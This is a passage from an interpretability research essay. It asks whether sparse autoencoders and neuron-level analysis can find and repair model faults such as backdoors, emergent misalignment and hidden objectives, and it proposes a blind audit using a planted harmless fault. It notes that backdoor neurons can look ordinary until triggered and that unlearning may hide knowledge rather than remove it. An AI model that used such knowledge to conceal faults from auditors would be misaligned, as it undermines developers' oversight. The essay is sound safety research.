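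Third, the correction may have worked by damaging the model more generally. Investigators can check for this by testing the model's other abilities, but even a precise edit is weaker evidence than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which a good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 at the less sparse settings, and the version with random directions scored 0.57–0.62. A version whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored up to 0.78. For this test, the researchers train a selector to choose which features to swap, and a good selector can apparently achieve a lot with a poor dictionary.

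These comparisons are slightly less damaging to SAEs than they look. The directions that had to stay close to their random starting points could still move until their cosine similarity with those points fell to 0.8, which left up to 36% of their squared length to be learned. When the directions could not move at all, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general. But a team that claims to have repaired an unseen fault should show that a random dictionary could not have done the same.

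Finally, an SAE may expose a fault because the fault happens to depend on one familiar concept. Emergent misalignment largely consisted of a nasty character becoming more active, and ordinary text is full of nasty characters. Exposing such a fault shows that the SAE has one useful feature for it, but is little evidence that the SAE would expose the next fault. The same researchers tested how complete a dictionary is likely to be by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, and TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well, and have a good feature for one fault, while missing most of what the network represents. To support a claim about the whole network, researchers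 would have to choose many faults in advance and report the results for all of them.

### What has to carry over

"Understanding" is also ambiguous, because different things can carry over from the SAE corpus to a new fault. The feature may carry over, meaning that it is active in the new situation and affects what the model does. Its label may carry over, meaning that a description based on ordinary text is still true. Or investigators may be able to use the features to predict what the model will do on untested inputs.

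A feature can carry over to a new behaviour even if its label does not describe that behaviour. In the Llama copy of the model with a hidden objective, one feature tracked many of the exploits, but on ordinary text it looked like a feature for technical language. The same thing can happen with a model's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John, so someone with only that description would not know that the neuron has the same effect in both cases.

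Prediction is the hardest test and matters most for safety. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a simplified model still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To do well, a model has to work out which closing bracket matches an opening bracket at least ten positions earlier. They then simplified the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, by keeping only the strongest few directions in the vectors it uses, as calculated from 1,000 training sequences.

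Four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right but the simplified model often made different predictions, so an investigator who studied the simplified model would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, in which each position could attend to only one earlier token, matched the original closely except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. There it did slightly better, so an investigator would have expected the original to succeed on some inputs where it fails.

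Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest on tasks that require precision, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the program. After they simplified one attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism), the model made the same prediction as before for repeated words 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% of the time on an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar input does not always produce one.

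They suggest two explanations, both of which could apply to SAEs. The simplification may leave out whatever was missing from the data used to make it. It may also leave out features that are present but weak, because they account for little of the variation in that data even though the model relies on them to generalise. The researchers compare this with early studies of the retina, which used images of simple bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object moving differently from its background, so those studies could not have shown what these neurons do.

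The experiments did not include SAEs, and the models were small. Still, an SAE is a simplification fitted to a corpus, and researchers usually judge it on more text of the same kind. They could instead use its features to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and check how often the predictions are right.

### Discovering a concept and acting on it

Peng and colleagues' rule is that SAEs have an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. This supports Casper's item less than it seems to, because they use "unknown" in a different sense. They mean that the researcher could not have named the concept in advance as the answer to their question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts how many people click on a headline. The concept may also be well represented in the language model and common in the SAE corpus.

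An investigator can therefore be unaware of a fault that is in the corpus, or know of one that isn't, such as a trigger phrase that a researcher has just invented. Casper's item requires a fault that is both unknown to the investigator and absent from the corpus. The successes in *Position*, such as finding what makes headlines popular or how a model plans a rhyme, involve unknown concepts, but they don't show that an SAE can recover one that is absent from the corpus.

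The essay also explains why discovery tolerates a poor feature better than repair does. Once researchers have put a concept into words, they no longer need the SAE. They can label the headlines for surprise directly and see whether the surprising ones get more clicks. The hypothesis could still be correct even if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines. But a repair that ablates a feature inherits all its mistakes, because the fault remains wherever the feature is wrongly inactive.

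A developer could use an SAE to discover the fault and another method to fix it. Peng and colleagues review a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and fine-tuning both put a chosen concept into a model's answers better than SAE steering did. If this also holds for faults, the best repair would be to read the SAE's features, describe the fault in words and fine-tune on correct answers. Such a repair would be useful, but it would support only half of Casper's inference, because fine-tuning can work even if the SAE didn't capture the fault's cause.

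### Could researchers do without a second model?

Many of these problems arise because an SAE is a second model with its own training corpus. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata questions whether researchers need a second model, and argues that a network's own neurons are its readable parts. The essay was published by Goodfire, the company that trained several of the SAEs in the experiments on open models.

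Cammarata thinks that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, partly because their tools were weak. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and about 7% more have two related jobs. In his view, most neurons that still look confusing started with one meaning and extended to a related one. One neuron detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

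If he is right, the contents of an SAE's training corpus matter much less. All of the model's training shaped its neurons, including any fine-tuning that introduced the fault, so someone who studies the neurons directly will not miss the fault because of a gap in the SAE's corpus.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage when the alternatives were random texts. New passages written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion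 tokens. This result is encouraging because it shows that some descriptions are useful beyond the texts they came from.

The others need more caution. It is much easier to distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare faults, because if a fault affects one token in 100,000, the weak activations behind it could all disappear without visibly changing the average.

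In a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that Goodfire's conclusions still depend on the prompts and documents its researchers chose. A good explanation should predict what a model will do in a new situation, and should be more informative than simply reading the prompt. The post suggests trying the method on kinds of text where an explanation might fail:

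- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words
- tokens known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks

The objection is fair, so studying neurons solves only part of the problem. It removes the need for a corpus to train an SAE, but investigators still need texts to find out what each neuron does. A neuron involved in a backdoor may look ordinary until the trigger appears.

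*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons someone would have to read in 23 open models, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest Sonnet SAE used fewer than 300 features per token. This comparison is rough because the neurons come from every layer, while the SAE covers only one and reconstructs it incompletely.

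Other researchers have been more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. However, others besides Goodfire have returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's computations about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

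*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to testing neurons for Casper's purpose. It compares the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but using them required neither labelled examples nor an extra dictionary. An SAE that recovers an absent behaviour would therefore also have to be compared with the model's own neurons.

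### Planting a fault and removing its traces

A decisive test needs a fault that researchers can describe exactly and whose ingredients they can remove from a corpus one at a time. Suppose they fine-tune a model to convert units incorrectly whenever a user mentions keeping bees. This is harmless and arbitrary, and it combines two ordinary subjects. The researchers could then train SAEs on five versions of a corpus, each with less of the relevant material than the one before:

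| Level | Closest material left in the SAE corpus | What the researchers have removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Conversations that show the fault | Nothing |
| 1 | Documents that describe the fault | Examples of it |
| 2 | Beekeepers converting units correctly | All mention of it |
| 3 | Beekeeping and unit conversion in separate texts | Texts that combine them |
| 4 | Unit conversion | Beekeeping |

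Levels 2 and 3 satisfy the lenient reading of Casper's item. Level 4 comes close to the strict reading, though nobody could remove every text about mistakes. The existing comparison on the Haiku model, with and without its training documents, had only two levels, so it could not show which kind of absence caused the failure. Level 3 would also provide a natural-language test that holds out a known combination of concepts, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues found missing from public benchmarks.

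The SAEs should be the same in every other way, including size, layer, starting values and order of training texts, and the researchers should replace each removed document with one of similar length and style. SAEs can turn out differently from different random starting values, so the researchers should train SAEs from several starting values at each level, using the same set each time. Otherwise, a feature might be missing at level 3 only by chance.

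Removing a fault from the text does not always remove it from the activations. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated web pages, and an SAE trained on the faulty model's activations could learn from them. The researchers should therefore mix plenty of ordinary conversation into the fine-tuning data. They should also train a second set of SAEs on the original model's activations and apply them to the faulty model. If only the SAEs trained on the faulty model succeed, these traces may be the reason.

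To check the corpus, the researchers could combine keyword searches, semantic search and a language model that reads the closest matches. They also need to estimate how much this check misses, for example by hiding 100 paraphrased examples of the fault in a copy of the corpus and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 of them, along with 38 near-copies that were already there, the corpus probably contained about 40 near-copies, so about two remain after the researchers remove the 38. If each mentions the relevant subject ten times, that leaves about 20 mentions, far below the 7,700 needed for an even chance of a feature in the earlier example.

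### Keeping the investigators blind

One team should plant the fault and another should look for it. The second team would receive a model and an SAE, and would know only that the model might have a fault. Some of the models should have no fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Feature labels should be based only on the SAE's training corpus, because labels based on the fault's data would reveal what the researchers had removed.

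AI agents could serve as the investigators, but detecting a modest advantage from the SAE would take many runs. If agents found the fault in 15% of runs without an SAE and 30% of runs with one, researchers would need about 120 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to test a dozen or so different faults, because success with a single fault, such as one involving beekeepers, might only show that this fault is easy to find.

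The investigators should submit a written diagnosis and a list of at most 100 suspicious features before anyone tells them about the fault. This makes it possible to calculate how well they would do by luck. If an SAE has 65,000 features and one of them is relevant, 100 features inspected at random will include it with probability

$$\frac{100}{65{,}000} \approx 0.15\%$$

so finding it would be impressive. But the figure rises quickly if the rules are loose. If 50 features would count as relevant, the chance of including at least one is about 7%. If there is one relevant feature but the investigators can try 150 unrelated ways of ranking the features and report the best, the chance is about 21%. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand which features count and how many lists each investigator may submit. They can identify the relevant features by testing which ones affect the planted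 behaviour, using examples that the investigators never see.

Even a result far better than chance would not prove that the SAE found the fault, because the investigators might have guessed it from the model's odd answers or found it by searching the text. The test therefore needs to compare investigators who have the same time and model access but different tools.

| Comparison | What the investigators would use | What it would mean if it did as well as the SAE |
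|---|---|---|
| Plain questioning | Conversation with the model | The fault was easy to find without looking inside |
| Random dictionary | Features with random directions and labels made in the usual way | A large choice of features was enough |
| Principal components | The main directions of variation in the activations | The SAE's training added little |
| Dense autoencoder | An autoencoder trained on the same corpus without the sparsity penalty | Sparsity was unnecessary |
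| Neurons | The model's own neurons, labelled from the same corpus | A second model was unnecessary |
| Linear probe | A classifier built from examples of faults they suspect | A good guess was enough |

A natural language autoencoder, like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Haiku model, could be another comparison, provided it started from a copy of the model without the fault.

### Measuring the repair

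The researchers should score the diagnosis and the repair separately. For the diagnosis, the investigators could predict the model's behaviour on 100 new prompts. Half should cause the fault, and the rest should be near misses, such as prompts in which a user mentions wasps or a beekeeper asks for a recipe. Another group would predict the model's behaviour on the same prompts after reading only those prompts and some of the model's ordinary answers. If both groups do equally well, the features have added nothing to the investigators' understanding.

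The investigators would then use the SAE to try to repair the model. The researchers would test the repaired model on beekeeping conversations the investigators have not seen, including some in other languages. They should also test whether the model can still answer questions about bees, convert units for everyone else, write coherently and pass a general knowledge test. Few developers would want a repair that removed the fault by making the model refuse to talk about bees.

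To measure general damage, the researchers could ablate randomly chosen features that change the activations by the same amount as the SAE repair. Suppose the fault appears in 90% of relevant conversations at first, 10% after the SAE repair and 60% after the random ablation. General damage could explain about 30 points of the repair's 80-point reduction, and only the other 50 would be evidence that the investigators chose the right features.

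The SAE repair should be compared with fine-tuning on a few hundred correct answers and with machine unlearning. All three should start from the same written diagnosis, so that the comparison tests only the repair. Even if the failure rate is low straight after the repair, the fault may still be there. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. To check for this, the researchers could fine-tune each repaired model on a handful of faulty conversions and measure how quickly the fault returns. If it returns after ten examples in the repaired model but takes 500 to appear in a model that never had it, the repair probably left the cause in place.

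### What the results would imply

The most informative result is the level at which the SAE stops working. If investigators succeed only at level 0, the SAE is mainly a way to search its corpus for examples of the fault. Success at level 1 but not level 2 would mean that the corpus must include a document describing the fault. Such an SAE would still help a developer who has all the training data, but semantic search might take fewer resources.

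Success down to level 3 would show that the SAE can represent a new combination of familiar concepts. This is probably what developers need most, since real faults are likely to involve concepts that are common in general text. Success would also support a limited form of Casper's conclusion, that the dictionary contains reusable parts, but only those that the corpus illustrates. If the SAE works at level 2 and fails at level 3, it has probably learned beekeeping and unit conversion as a single mixed feature, or its encoder cannot separate them. The researchers could find out which by running sparse coding with the same dictionary. If this recovers both concepts, the encoder is at fault; otherwise, the dictionary probably is.

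Success at level 4 would be much more surprising. If random dictionaries, principal components and the dense autoencoder all failed on the same faults, Casper's explanation would be hard to avoid. But the investigators would still have to explain how they succeeded. They might have noticed features for insects, honey and farming that together identify beekeeping, just as features for other objects identified most photographs of the tench. That would be real generalisation, but from concepts closely related to the missing one. The researchers could repeat the test with those subjects removed too, and see how much they can remove before the SAE fails.

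The SAE may be more useful for diagnosing a fault than for repairing it, or the reverse. If the investigators can describe the fault but fine-tuning repairs it better than ablating the SAE's features, developers should use the SAE for discovery. If ablating the features removes the fault cleanly but nobody can say what was wrong, the SAE gives developers control without much understanding, and they have no way to know which related faults remain.

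If every method fails, a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the fault can help show why. A successful probe would prove that the information is in the activations and that the blind methods could not find it. A failure would prove less, because the fault could still be in the activations and recoverable by a better method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give rough figures for a model that represents a million concepts, with 100 active at once. A linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover the concepts, but in principle a non-linear method needs only about 920. Many language models have around 4,000, which is enough for the non-linear method but not for the linear one.
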